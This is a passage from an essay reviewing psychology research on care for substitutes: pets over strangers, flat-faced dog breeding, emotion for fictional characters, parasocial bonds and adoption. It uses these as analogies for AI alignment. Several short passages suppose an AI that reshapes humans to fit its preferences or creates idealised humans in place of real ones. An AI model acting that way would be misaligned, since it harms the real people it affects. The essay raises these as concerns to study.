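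These percentages probably overstate how many people would choose a pet. Topolski and colleagues recruited some participants through a social website for pet owners, and more than two-thirds of the sample were women. The questions always began with the tourist and ended with close relatives, which may have encouraged participants to change their answers as the series went on. The choices were also hypothetical, and we don't know what participants would do in a real emergency. *1 in 5 Dog Owners Will Save a Puppy’s Life Over Yours* (Dillion, Devine and Gray, 2025) gives a lower figure in its title.

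Adults strongly favour people over animals that are nobody's in particular. Kinship's *Why Do Children Prefer to Save Dogs Over People?* describes an online game about self-driving cars in which sparing people over animals was one of the strongest preferences worldwide. It also describes a study led by Matti Wilks and Lucius Caviola in which almost all the adults would save one person over even a hundred dogs, but many of the children, aged five to nine, valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Adults may therefore have learned to prioritise humans.

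When participants in these experiments saved a pet instead of a person, the person was almost always a stranger, such as a tourist, and rarely a close relative, such as a brother. This weakens the hope that a little concern for people would be enough in an AI, because an AI would have no relatives among the people it affected and most of them would be strangers to it. More encouragingly, about 60 per cent of participants still saved the tourist, mostly because of a principle about human life in general.

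### Flat-faced dogs

Care for a substitute can also harm the substitute. Pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs have large round heads, big eyes and very short noses, so their faces resemble a human infant's more than a wolf's does. Breeders produced this look by selecting dogs with shorter skulls, but the soft tissue inside the head did not shrink to match, and in many dogs of these breeds it partly blocks the airway. These dogs snore, overheat and struggle to exercise, and some collapse.

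In 2024, Kirsten McMillan and colleagues at the charity Dogs Trust estimated lifespans from records of more than 580,000 British dogs. The median was about 11 years for flat-faced breeds and nearly 13 for breeds with medium-length muzzles. Breeds also differ in other ways, so face shape may not account for the whole gap.

Many owners don't recognise their dogs' health problems. Rowena Packer and colleagues at the Royal Veterinary College reported in 2012 that 58 per cent of owners whose dogs had clear signs of obstructed breathing said their dog had no breathing problem. Some regarded noisy breathing as normal for the breed. In 2019 Packer's group surveyed more than 2,000 owners of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs. About 18 per cent reported breathing problems in their dogs, and a fifth of the dogs had had surgery for a condition related to their body shape. Yet 71 per cent of owners rated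 their dog's health as very good or the best possible, and only 7 per cent thought it worse than average for the breed.

Ignorance therefore explains some of the demand, but probably not all of it. In a further study in 2020, 93 per cent of owners of these breeds wanted the same breed again, though only about two-thirds would recommend it to others. They praised the dogs' temperament and said they suited small homes and families with children. Owners are also likely to remember their affection for a dog better than its vet's bills. Those whose dogs had more health problems were less keen to get the same breed again, so knowledge does have some effect.

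Fashion can also make a breed popular, whatever its face looks like. Herzog and his colleagues examined American Kennel Club records covering tens of millions of puppies. New registrations of Irish setters, which have long muzzles, rose from 2,526 in 1961 to 61,549 in 1974, then fell to 7 per cent of that peak by 1984. Registrations of Old English sheepdogs rose a hundredfold after Disney released *The Shaggy Dog*. Across 80 breeds, popularity was unrelated to lifespan or good behaviour, and breeds prone to more genetic disorders tended to be more popular (a correlation of 0.58). Vets may have identified more disorders in popular breeds because they see more of those dogs. Even so, buyers were not selecting for health, and much of their taste seems to come from copying other people.

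Flat-faced dogs are the closest real parallel to an AI that keeps humans but edits them to suit its preferences. Owners went on wanting dogs, but over many generations breeders changed the dogs themselves. By Archer's measure, which counts numbers, the pug is a very successful parasite, yet the features people like may leave an individual pug barely able to breathe. A cuckoo chick, by contrast, benefits from its exaggerated begging.

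The same owners often care a great deal about what their dog needs. A fifth of the dogs in the 2019 survey had had operations, which somebody presumably paid for. People who responded only to a flat face would have no reason to pay for surgery to open the dog's airway, since it barely changes how the dog looks. Archer mentions a custody dispute in which a Florida judge inspected a dog's new home to check that the garden had enough shade. So attachment to an individual animal determines how well its owner treats it, but a preference for certain features can still determine which animals exist. Good treatment does little to correct the harm done by breeding, because an owner who pays for one pug's operation may well buy another when it dies.

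## The puzzle of emotion toward fictional characters and experiments on it

A pug can at least enjoy the affection it gets, but a reader who pities Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel who throws herself under a train, pities someone who never lived. The reader knows this from the first page, so fiction is a good test of whether knowing that care is misdirected corrects it.

### Radford's three claims

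In 1975 the philosopher Colin Radford asked how we can be moved by Anna's fate when we know that Tolstoy invented her. Philosophers call his puzzle the *paradox of fiction* and usually state it as three claims:

1. We feel genuine emotions, such as pity, for fictional characters.
2. To feel a genuine emotion for someone, we must believe that they exist.
3. We do not believe that fictional characters exist.

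Each claim has some appeal, but they cannot all be true. Cova and Teroni (2016) note in *Is the Paradox of Fiction Soluble in Psychology?* that "exist" has to cover the dead and people not yet born, since people can pity Julius Caesar.

The second claim looks the easiest to give up. In an online survey of 200 Americans, Cova and Teroni found that only 37 per cent accepted it in one wording and 28 per cent in another. Most of those who rejected it pointed out that people care about characters in books and films. But that reply assumes the first claim, and Radford argued for the second.

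Suppose a man tells you a harrowing story about his sister, then admits that he has no sister. Your distress stops, just as fear for a friend ends when you hear that he is safe. Radford thought the best explanation was that such feelings depend on believing that the suffering or danger is real. Yet readers of *Anna Karenina* pity Anna even though they know from the start that she doesn't exist. A good solution has to explain why knowing that a person is invented stops your distress about the sister but not readers' pity for Anna.

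### Attempts at a solution

Radford concluded that we do pity Anna and are wrong to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction* quotes him as calling our response "irrational, incoherent, and inconsistent". He takes both kinds of case at face value, but he condemns a response that almost nobody regards as a fault. An adult who hung garlic round the house to keep out vampires would look foolish, but one who was frightened during a Dracula film would not. Cova and Teroni argue that an emotion should be judged by the standards of the mental state it is based on. People should drop a belief when they learn that it is false, but it is not a mistake to keep imagining something they know is false. Tamar Szabó Gendler and Karson Kovakovich added in 2006 that people need emotions about unreal events to make sensible decisions, because every option they consider is still imaginary.

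Barrie Paskins suggested that pity for Anna is pity for any real people in her position. If he is right, the pity is not misdirected. Radford replied in *The Essential Anna*. One difficulty for Paskins's view is that readers do not check whether such people exist, and would hardly stop pitying Anna if they learned that none did.

Kendall Walton denied the first claim in 1978. A man watching a horror film may tense his muscles and clutch his chair while his pulse races, but he does not try to leave the cinema. Walton called the man's state "quasi-fear", meaning real bodily feelings that the man uses in a game of make-believe in which he is afraid. A child who runs shrieking from a father pretending to be a monster is playing a simpler version of the game. Noël Carroll objected that our feelings for characters are too intense for this to be plausible, and Walton replied that a feeling's intensity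 does not determine what kind of feeling it is. Cova and Teroni raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that the same emotion can rest on different mental states. People feel ashamed of something indecent they have done, but also at the mere thought of doing it. If shame does not require belief, it is unclear why pity should.

Carroll and Peter Lamarque rejected the second claim, arguing that a vivid thought is enough. Someone standing safely behind a railing can shudder at the thought of falling without believing that she will fall. But in Radford's example, the listener's distress goes away once the man admits that he invented his suffering sister, even though the listener can still think vividly about her. Cova and Teroni suggest that the listener's pity rested on a belief, which the admission destroyed, while the reader's pity rests either on imagining or on a belief about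 what happens in the novel. The fact that Anna is fictional undermines neither. One objection to the first version is that reading a novel does not feel like entertaining a supposition. An objection to the second is that a reader who kept thinking "in the novel, Anna dies" might find it hard to become absorbed.

Gendler offered a different kind of explanation in 2008, when she coined the word *alief* for an automatic response that can conflict with belief. An alief combines a representation, a feeling and an urge to act. Visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon believe it will hold them, yet they tremble and want to step back. In a 1986 experiment that Cova and Teroni cite, people were disgusted by chocolate shaped like faeces, although they knew it was chocolate.

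Alief is close to cue-triggered care. It fits a sudden fright in the cinema or pity for a crying child on the screen, but it fits pity for Anna Karenina less well. Her readers have only printed words, and to pity her they have to understand her marriage, her affair and her separation from her son. They also feel no urge to pull her off the rails. Their pity is concept-mediated, but learning that she does not exist leaves it largely intact. So an AI might have an accurate concept of a human being and still care about one it knew to be imaginary.

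### The same clip with two labels

Psychologists have tested how much knowing that a story is fictional affects people's emotions by presenting material as real to some people and as invented to others. Many of the early results are hard to use, as Humbert-Droz, Garcia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lost in Intensity*. In 2009 Thalia Goldstein showed people excerpts from popular films and told them either that the film-makers had based the plot on their own lives or that they had invented it. She found no difference in sadness or anxiety. But even viewers who know that a plot is based on fact are still watching actors in a feature film. LaMarre and Landreville found that a documentary about the Rwandan genocide aroused more guilt than a dramatised film about it, but the two films also differed in many other ways.

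Goldstein also asked participants to recall a sad event of their own. According to Futility Closet's *Safe Tears* (2019), they reported about as much sadness over the films as over the memory, but the memory made them more anxious.

Other researchers asked participants to imagine that the injuries in pictures of mutilated bodies were the work of make-up artists. This reduced the emotional response, but someone who follows the instruction may see only an uninjured actor. Following it is more like learning that the man in the pub has no sister than like reading Tolstoy.

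Sperduti, Arcangeli and colleagues (2016), in *The paradox of fiction*, avoided these problems. They showed 29 young adults 36 silent, realistic clips, each about four or five seconds long. A label presented each clip either as real footage or as part of a mock documentary, and they swapped the labels between participants. Electrodes on the fingers recorded changes in sweating, a measure of bodily arousal. Participants then watched the clips again without labels and rated them. For the negative clips, the averages were:

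| Measure | Presented as real | Presented as fictional |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of emotion (0 to 7) | 5.48 | 5.02 |
| Pleasantness (0 very negative, 7 very positive) | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Skin response | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| How fictional the clip seemed (0 real, 7 fictional) | 1.46 | 2.15 |

The fictional label lowered the intensity of negative emotion by 0.46 points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation. It did not significantly change the skin response, or the intensity of emotion for positive and neutral clips. The effect size for the interaction between label and clip type (partial eta squared) was 0.12. Neutral clips scored about 1.4 for intensity under either label, so negative clips kept about 88 per cent of their extra intensity over neutral clips when labelled fictional.

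The emotion may be less resistant to knowledge than it looks, because participants hardly believed the label. They rated the negative clips presented as fictional at 2.15 on a scale where 7 meant fictional, so on average they still thought the clips fairly real. They also gave all their ratings on the second viewing and had to remember which label had come with which clip. But the drop in intensity is itself uncertain. In a second analysis that allowed for differences between clips and participants, Sperduti and colleagues estimated it at 0.40 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from zero to 0.81.

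Humbert-Droz and colleagues describe two similar experiments with longer material (five-minute videos and one-page texts). In the first, 46 women judged whether each item was real. The more fictional they thought a sad item was, the less sadness they reported (a correlation of −0.34), though strong feelings may have made an item seem more real. In the second, the experimenters assigned the labels, and people again reported less sadness when they thought an item was fictional. Skin responses to the sad videos also differed in the direction expected from weaker sadness, but heart rate and frowning did not. Because only one of the three bodily measures differed, the result could be due to chance.

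How strongly a story moves people may depend less on whether they know it is invented than on whether they are thinking about that fact. In experiments that NYU Stern summarises, films that people believed to be fictional affected them as strongly as films they believed to be based on fact, except when breaks gave viewers time to reflect that the story was not true. The comparison has the same weakness as Goldstein's, but an effect of attention would explain why absorbed readers can weep for Anna while knowing she is fictional.

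Personal relevance can also strengthen the response. Sperduti and colleagues found that people rated positive clips as more intense when the clips reminded them of their own lives, whether or not the clips were labelled "fiction". In *When a Story Feels Like Mine* (2026), 31 older adults read four health stories written by a language model. When asked which story made them empathise most, 22 chose a personalised one. Only 19 chose a personalised story as the most authentic, which is within the range of chance. However, some readers are put off by learning that an AI wrote a story, which is different from learning whether its events happened. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), reactions to AI authorship ranged from indifference to no longer valuing the stories at all.

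All these comparisons try to keep the content the same, but novelists and film-makers can choose whatever content moves people most. The philosopher Alex Neill observed that he might feel more for a character than for starving people he heard about on the news. *Quantifying and explaining the rise of fiction* (2025) proposes that invention appeals to audiences because it allows exaggerated content, and compares this to supernormal stimuli in animals. If so, knowing that a story is fictional may weaken the response somewhat while the exaggeration more than makes up for it, although none of the label experiments tested this.

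### What experiments can settle

Several philosophers think the paradox was never real. Robert Stecker and Derek Matravers argue that the second claim came from an outdated theory of emotion, or from no good theory at all, so we can drop it. Cova and Teroni reply that Radford drew the claim from everyday cases like the invented sister, which still need explaining whatever theory psychologists now prefer. Experiments in which people feel less once they regard something as unreal support Radford's observation. Cova and Teroni still expect a full theory of the emotions to solve the puzzle, probably by replacing the second claim with a better explanation of those cases.

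Measuring the intensity of these emotions is less clearly useful. Sperduti and colleagues concluded from their skin data that emotions about fiction are genuine. Jérôme Pelletier, a co-author of that study, later took the same results as a reason to call them quasi-emotions. Humbert-Droz and colleagues point out that Walton never predicted quasi-emotions would be weaker, so these results don't count against him. On his account, the important difference between quasi-emotions and genuine emotions is in what people are inclined to do.

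### Weeping without calling the police

Audiences weep at a murder on stage, but they don't call the police. In 1925, the psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that art characteristically arouses intense emotions that do not turn into action, as Iosifyan and Wolfe (2024) recount in *Buffering effect of fiction on negative emotions*. The obvious explanation is that knowing the murder is fictional stops people from acting but leaves the emotion in place.

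Staying in one's seat is weak evidence for this. People watching a documentary about a real war also stay seated, because running away from a screen would achieve nothing. People reading about the suffering of a real person long dead do nothing because it is too late to help. Humbert-Droz and colleagues raise both problems and suggest a virtual-reality game in which players could help characters, some invented and others controlled by real people.

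Someone who looks through a neighbour's window and sees a man being stabbed will probably call the police, but not if the stabbing is on the neighbour's television. The two scenes might look much the same and be equally shocking, but the observer acts differently because they believe only one is real. Knowing that a scene is fictional can evidently prevent action even when it does little to reduce the feeling.

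Feelings about fiction lead to some actions. A viewer may lock the door after a vampire film, and a reader may give to charity after a novel about poverty. Some people have even tried to help the character. Readers wrote to Charles Dickens in 1841 begging him to spare Little Nell, the dying girl in *The Old Curiosity Shop*. Arthur Conan Doyle killed Sherlock Holmes in 1893 and brought him back after years of complaints from readers. In 1988 DC Comics let readers vote by telephone, at 50 cents a call, on whether Batman's young partner Jason Todd should survive an explosion. They voted 5,343 to 5,271 for him to die.

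These campaigners knew the characters were fictional. They wrote to the author or rang the publisher, who controlled what happened next, and not to a doctor or the police. Some probably wanted more stories rather than a longer life for Holmes, and the people who paid to have Jason Todd killed would presumably not have voted for a real boy's death. Knowing the characters were fictional affected how people acted and what they thought was at stake, but it did not stop them from acting when there was something they could do.

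This makes the human case less reassuring as a guide to AI. Readers do nothing for Anna partly because nothing they could do would help her. Habryka's idealised human does not exist either, but an AI powerful enough to worry him might be able to create one. If the AI wanted such beings to exist, knowing that they did not would give it a reason to make them.

### Whether fiction increases concern for real people

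Feeling for characters might also be good practice for feeling for people. In 2013 David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction did better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues failed to reproduce the result in 2016 with nearly 800 participants, and a large project that repeated experiments from *Nature* and *Science* also failed to reproduce it in 2018. That year, a meta-analysis by David Dodell-Feder and Diana Tamir combined 14 studies and found that reading fiction improved such skills by about 0.15 standard deviations on average, a small effect.

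Even that benefit may not be specific to fiction. In two studies with 268 and 362 participants, *Fact or fiction?* compared people who read literary fiction, true stories, other non-fiction or nothing. Those who read anything scored higher than those who read nothing. *Fiction and Social Cognition*, a review of earlier experiments, is more favourable to fiction and credits it with changing attitudes as well as social skills.

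A person can recognise that somebody is sad without caring about it, as a good swindler does. There is less evidence about behaviour. Dan Johnson reported in 2012 that people who were more absorbed in a story were more likely to help an experimenter pick up dropped pens. But kind people may become absorbed in stories more easily, and picking up pens takes little effort.

Some writers have feared that fiction uses up concern that real people need. William James described a Russian lady who weeps over the characters in a play while her coachman freezes to death outside, which would be a clear case of displacement. James was worried that such feelings don't lead to action. Plato worried instead that people feel too much, and Denham's *Making Sorrow Sweet* quotes a passage from the *Republic* in which he says that poetry waters feelings we ought to dry up. *Is there truth in fiction?* reports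 a more favourable view from the literary scholar Suzanne Keen, who thinks people can engage deeply with characters because characters make no demands on them. The readers of novels about dementia in that study found this distance useful for thinking about a real illness.

Nobody seems to have tested James's story directly. In the closest experiments, Iosifyan and Wolfe asked people to imagine unpleasant pictures either as scenes they were witnessing or as scenes from a film, then showed them a different set of unpleasant pictures or videos. Those who had imagined a film reported weaker negative emotions about the new material and less desire to reduce them. They may have kept treating what they saw as a film. Weaker distress also does not always mean less concern, since a nurse who is calm at the sight of blood may be more useful than a visitor who is horrified by it. To test James's fear,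 experimenters would have to give people who had just seen a play a chance to make some sacrifice to help a real person, and compare them with people who had not seen it.

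## Studies of attachment to media figures

A viewer may watch the same newsreader or soap-opera character for decades. Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl described the effect of such long acquaintance in a 1956 essay. Radio and television hosts talked to their audiences as if to friends, and people at home came to feel that they knew the hosts. *Attachment to Media Characters* quotes Horton and Wohl's phrase for this, a "seeming face-to-face relationship". Researchers now call a one-sided attachment to a media figure or character a *parasocial bond*.

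Horton and Wohl relied on watching and listening to broadcasters, not on experiments, according to AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction*. Many studies have followed. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 from 2016 to 2020 alone. Unlike Anna, many of the figures in these studies are real people, so a fan's affection can help or harm them.

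### Measuring the bond

Researchers measure parasocial bonds with questionnaires. Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell published the best known in 1985, after asking viewers about their favourite local newscaster. Viewers rated how much they agreed that the newscaster was like an old friend, that they would like to meet the newscaster, and that they felt sorry for the newscaster after a mistake. Researchers still adapt this scale for YouTubers and other online figures. A newer scale, the Multidimensional Measure of Parasocial Relationships, has 18 items covering feelings, behaviour, thoughts and decisions.

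Other researchers borrow scales designed for friendship. In *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs*, Lotun, Lamarche and colleagues (2024) asked people whether a YouTube creator "sees the 'real' me" and whether they tell the creator important personal things. Someone who has never met the creator can answer yes to the first question only in a loose sense.

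Most of these items concern how close the fan feels to the figure and what the fan gets from the bond, and few concern what the fan would give up for the figure's sake. A high score is therefore good evidence of attachment but weaker evidence of care.

### When a programme or character ends

If viewers are attached to characters, losing one should upset them. Cohen (2003), in *Parasocial Breakups*, asked 381 Israeli adults to imagine that their favourite television personality, real or fictional, had gone off the air. They rated 13 possible reactions from 1 (not true at all) to 5 (very true).

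| Expected reaction | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Watch another programme with the same personality | 2.65 |
| Find a different personality to like | 2.44 |
| Miss the personality | 1.89 |
| Feel sad | 1.45 |
| Feel lonely | 1.38 |
| Feel like I lost a close friend | 1.33 |
| All 13 reactions | 1.74 |

Most people expected to mind very little if they lost their favourite. They were more ready to find a new favourite than to miss the old one, unlike Nozick's lovers, who do not look to replace their partner with someone better. The stronger someone's bond, the more distress they expected (a correlation of 0.58). A group of 82 teenagers at a Haifa school expected more distress than the adults did, with an average of 2.14. Cohen suggests that some people may have been embarrassed to admit how much they would care, or that imagining a loss may not predict the reaction to a real one.

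*Parasocial break-up from favorite television characters* (Cohen, 2004) found that adults with an anxious, ambivalent style of attachment to other people expected the worst reactions to losing their favourite television figure. About 63 per cent of the adults chose the host of a news, current affairs or talk show. For a bond of a given strength, people expected to be more upset about losing a fictional character than a real person, perhaps because a host who leaves a show still exists, whereas a character may not appear again.

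Two American studies examined students' reactions when television shows actually ended or were interrupted. After the last episode of *Friends* in 2004, Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed 279 students. CQUniversity's *Neighbours vs Friends* reports that those with a stronger bond to their favourite character felt more as though they had been through a break-up. The strength of the bond predicted distress better than anything else Eyal and Cohen measured, though lonelier students were also more upset. In 2008 a writers' strike stopped new episodes of many shows, and researchers questioned more than 400 students. Those who watched for companionship were the most distressed, according to Scientific American's *Loss of TV Friends Can Cause Distress*.

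In *Farewell on screen*, Möri (2024) says that viewers react to such losses much as people react to the end of a social relationship. The reactions are similar in kind and in who suffers most. Cohen's averages are no evidence that the typical viewer grieves for a character as they would for a friend. The *Friends* survey also measured the bond after the series had ended, when an upset student might have remembered it as stronger than it was.

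### Whether a favourite programme relieves loneliness

Jaye Derrick, Shira Gabriel and Kurt Hugenberg proposed that a favourite programme can give people a sense of belonging when they don't get it from real company. They called this the social surrogacy hypothesis and tested it in four studies, published as *Social surrogacy* (2009).

In the first, 701 students rated how likely they were to do various things when lonely, and how lonely they would feel while doing them. They reported turning to favourite programmes when lonely and feeling less lonely as they watched. The other three studies were experiments:

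- Half of 102 students wrote about a fight with someone close, and the other half listed objects in their homes. They then described watching either a favourite programme or whatever was on. Recalling a fight led students to write for longer about a favourite programme, but not about other television.
- With 116 participants, thinking about a favourite programme protected self-esteem and mood from the usual effects of recalling a fight. It also seemed to reduce feelings of rejection, but that result was only a trend, according to *All I need is a TV show* (2009).
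- Another 222 participants wrote about a favourite programme, about programmes they watched when nothing else was on, or about an academic success. Words to do with rejection came to mind less readily after writing about the favourite.

These results concern the memory of a programme, since nobody in the experiments watched television. A favourite programme is also more enjoyable than whatever is on, and enjoyment might cheer someone up without any sense of company. The last experiment partly answers this objection, since remembering an academic success is presumably pleasant too. The University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) reports that Derrick and her colleagues left open whether a programme satisfies the need for company or only suppresses it. If it only suppresses the need, a viewer might stop looking for friends while still lacking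 them.

*Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?* later adapted the third study from television to video games and found no benefit. The 359 players first wrote about a time when someone close had rejected them, then about either a role-playing game with characters they liked or a game without characters, such as Tetris. The average belonging score was 6.37 in the first group and 6.27 in the second, a difference small enough to rule out even a modest effect. About 89 per cent of the first group reported a bond with a character, so a lack of attachment can't explain the result.

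The problem may have been the rejection task. Players who wrote about a game without characters felt no less belonging at the end than at the start (6.27, compared with 6.18). Either the task had not hurt them or they had already recovered, so there was no lost belonging for a favourite character to restore. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against social surrogacy, but the evidence in favour is also limited, since it comes mainly from one team and from short writing exercises.

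### Replacing friends, compensating for them or accompanying them

Parasocial bonds might displace friendships, so that people neglect the friends they have. They might instead provide company for people who already have few friends, or exist alongside friendships, as an interest in football does.

In *Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships*, Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier (2020) combined 120 studies from four decades and found no significant relationship between social deficiencies and parasocial bonds. They concluded that the bonds extend people's social lives rather than substitute for them. If the bonds mainly compensated for missing friends, lonely people should have stronger ones.

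That is the best single piece of evidence on the question, but the lack of a correlation doesn't rule out that people use these bonds to compensate for loneliness. Suppose lonely people form stronger bonds, and the bonds then make them less lonely. The two effects could cancel out, and a survey would find no link between loneliness and bonds even though the bonds were working as Derrick and her colleagues proposed. Stein also points out in *Feeling better* that the same meta-analysis found a strong association between bonds and more immediate social needs. Someone may turn to a character on a bad evening without being lonely in general.

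People may also compensate for the specific kind of relationship they lack. Most earlier research concerned friendship-like bonds. Nicole Liebers studied romantic ones, and PsyPost's *People with unfulfilled romantic needs form stronger attachments* reports that people with unmet romantic needs had stronger attachments to fictional characters.

The pandemic was a natural test because it cut people off from friends whether or not they were lonely by temperament. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study shows how parasocial relationships changed over time* (2021) describes a study in which 166 people named four close friends and answered questions about them and about favourite characters in four surveys between April and June 2020. Stein counts this study among the evidence that people seek out media figures to meet a need for connection. But the lockdowns also gave people more time to watch television,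 and almost everyone was under some restriction, so the effects of losing company are hard to separate from those of extra viewing.

Lotun and colleagues studied how useful people think bonds with media figures are. In their first study, 1,688 people rated a close friend or relative, an acquaintance, and two YouTube creators on how well each could meet emotional needs, such as cheering them up. Close friends and relatives scored highest. The creator participants felt they knew best came second, ahead of the acquaintance. A second study of 501 people found the same order, including for celebrities and fictional characters.

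However, Lotun and colleagues' instructions favoured the creator by asking participants to think of an acquaintance they would be unlikely to confide in and a creator they might want to confide in. Ten YouTubers had also recruited the first study's participants through their own videos. Even so, participants rated favourite creators no higher than acquaintances on responsiveness, the sense that someone understands and supports you.

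In Lotun and colleagues' third study, 896 people recalled being either hurt or supported by someone close to them and then rated a favourite creator. The researchers had predicted that those who recalled being hurt would find the creator more responsive. They found no such effect overall, only a small one among people with high self-esteem. The researchers acknowledge that they never put a creator and a friend in direct competition, which a test of displacement would require.

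Surveys of influencers' followers have a related weakness, because they often question people only once, which makes it hard to tell what causes what. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Parasocial Engagement With Social Media Influencers and Mental Health Outcomes*, combined 17 studies, 14 of which had this design. Stronger involvement with influencers correlated with better outcomes such as well-being (0.38), but also with worse ones such as social media addiction (0.24). Involvement may do some good and some harm, but a person who spends hours a day on a platform would probably score high on both involvement and addiction even if neither affected the other. Liu and Lee (2024), in *Social media influencers and followers’ loneliness*, found signs that contact with influencers can increase loneliness as well as a sense of belonging, but in a single survey it is hard to tell whether the contact makes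 people lonelier or lonely people follow more influencers.

The evidence suggests that attachments to media figures accompany friendships and sometimes compensate for a lack of them. They seem rarely to replace friendships, but researchers have hardly tested for this. Studies have mostly recorded how viewers feel, and rarely how much time or help viewers' friends receive. As with pets, a study that followed the same people before and after they formed the attachment would provide better evidence than more one-off questionnaires.

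### The persona and the person

Horton and Wohl used the word *persona* for the figure that an audience knows. *Parasocial interaction* (2020) explains that performers create an illusion of intimacy by using a conversational style, gestures and programme formats that address viewers directly. The persona may have little in common with the performer at home. Horton and Wohl thought that personas appealed to followers partly because they were reliable and brought no unpleasant surprises.

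One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio show of around 1950 in which an unnamed woman spoke to each listener as if he were her lover. She received thousands of letters, some proposing marriage. The men who wrote them can hardly have been attached to the woman herself, since they did not even know her name.

When a media figure's persona conflicts with the actual person, fans have to favour one of them. In February 2024 the public learned that Karina, a singer in the South Korean group aespa, was dating the actor Lee Jae-wook. Some of her fans sent a truck with an electronic billboard to her agency's offices. They used it to ask, "Is the love given to you by your fans not enough?", accuse her of betraying them, and threaten lower album sales and empty concert seats unless she apologised. Karina published a handwritten apology in early March. About four weeks later,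 Lee's agency announced that the couple had separated.

These fans had supported Karina for years, but they treated an ordinary part of her life as an injury to themselves. They seem to have been attached to a persona, a singer who belonged to her audience, and they pressured the real woman to match it. They may still have known the difference between the two and preferred the persona. Korean agencies have long marketed their singers as romantically available and discouraged them from dating, so some fans may have felt cheated of something they had paid for.

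Other fans take the performer's side. In 2008 a Los Angeles court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, which gave her father and others control of her money and much of her life. Some fans came to suspect she did not want it and campaigned under the slogan "Free Britney". In June 2021 Spears told the court that the arrangement was abusive and asked for it to end. Her manager resigned in July, saying she intended to retire, which would have meant no more concerts or albums. The campaign continued, and a judge ended the conservatorship that November. Spears credited the fans with helping to save her life.

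Both groups knew their singer almost entirely through the media, but the Spears campaigners responded to evidence of what she wanted, even when that might have meant losing the performer they enjoyed. An attachment formed at a distance can therefore still be to the actual person. They still knew little about her, though. When she deleted her Instagram account in January 2023, worried fans asked the police to check on her, and she complained that they had gone too far and invaded her privacy. Neither case shows which response is more common. Many of Karina's own fans defended her, and trucks and rallies attract more reporters than fans who quietly wish a singer well.

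The Karina case is a close parallel to Habryka's idealised human, because an improved version of Karina competed with the real one and left her worse off. Like her fans, an AI that learned about people mostly from text would know them largely as they present themselves. However, the fans could only press Karina to change, and could not build a singer who suited them better.

Companies can now create characters with no private life that could contradict the persona. Three of the studies that Li and colleagues combined concerned computer-generated characters of this kind, called virtual influencers. *Loneliness to consumption intention* treats chatbot companion apps as an extension of parasocial interaction and notes that their characters reply to each user personally and in real time, which may make the bond feel mutual. There is no performer behind such a character whose wishes could conflict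 with the user's attachment to it. If the attachment harms any real person, it will be the user or someone the user neglects.

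## Whether people who reflect correct or endorse care for substitutes

People who use companion apps generally know that there is nobody behind the character, and some become attached to it anyway. People can respond differently to knowing that the same object is a substitute. In July 2016 a police officer in Keene, New Hampshire, broke a car window to save what looked like a dying baby, and stopped trying to save it as soon as he realised it was a very lifelike doll. The doll's owner had always known what it was. She collected such dolls and said they helped her cope with the death of her son.

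The officer withdrew his care and the owner endorsed hers, but people can also keep the feeling and act against it. A woman whose dog has just eaten may still feel sorry for it when it stares at her plate, but she doesn't feed it.

None of these responses would necessarily protect people from an AI with misdirected concern. An AI that endorsed its substitute would keep caring about it, and one that withdrew its concern from the substitute might not transfer it to people. The officer, for example, did not look for a real baby.

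### Adoptive parents

Adoption is the clearest case of endorsement. Parents who adopt a stranger's child usually know that they are not related to it, so they are not deceived. They could accept that parental love evolved because it usually benefited the carer's own offspring, and love the child no less. Evolution explains why people are capable of such love, but accepting that explanation need not change the parents' love for this particular child.

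Adoptive parents also look after their children well. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared how much time, money and attention different kinds of American family gave to young schoolchildren. Couples who had adopted gave more than any other group. Much of the difference was due to their higher incomes and education. After adjusting for these, the researchers found that adoptive couples gave about as much as couples raising their own genetic children. Adopters are screened by agencies and usually want a child very much, so they are not typical of people who might end up caring for a stranger's child.

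In 2009, Kyle Gibson partly avoided this problem by studying parents who had raised both adopted and genetic children. He found no general favouritism towards the genetic children. Parents had given the adopted children more of some kinds of help, apparently because those children had more difficulties. This is also good evidence against displacement, since the adopted children took nothing obvious from their siblings.

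Adoptive parents can understand exactly why natural selection favoured caring for one's own offspring and still reasonably endorse their care for an adopted child. It is harder to know what this implies for AI, because the child a couple might have conceived had they not adopted never exists and so loses nothing, whereas people who lost an AI's concern to a substitute would already be alive.

### Teaching donors about the pull of a single victim

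Psychologists have tested whether people change how they give after learning what influences them. Much of this work concerns the *identifiable victim effect*, a tendency to give more to one particular victim than to many victims described by numbers. Loewenstein and Small argue that such uneven sympathy can misdirect help. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans donated much more blood even though demand had not risen, and a large surplus went to waste. Loewenstein and Small also suggest that gifts to victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami may have displaced later gifts to survivors of an earthquake in Pakistan.

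In the best-known experiment on correcting the effect, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each for an unrelated survey. They then gave each person a letter asking for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The others gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The average gifts were:

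| Appeal | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

After the lesson, people treated the two appeals almost alike, but only because they halved their gifts to Rokia. Gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. Small and colleagues concluded that "insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness". They also pointed out that no amount is the correct one to give, so people could learn from the lesson that their giving was inconsistent, but not whether to give less to Rokia or more in response to the statistics.

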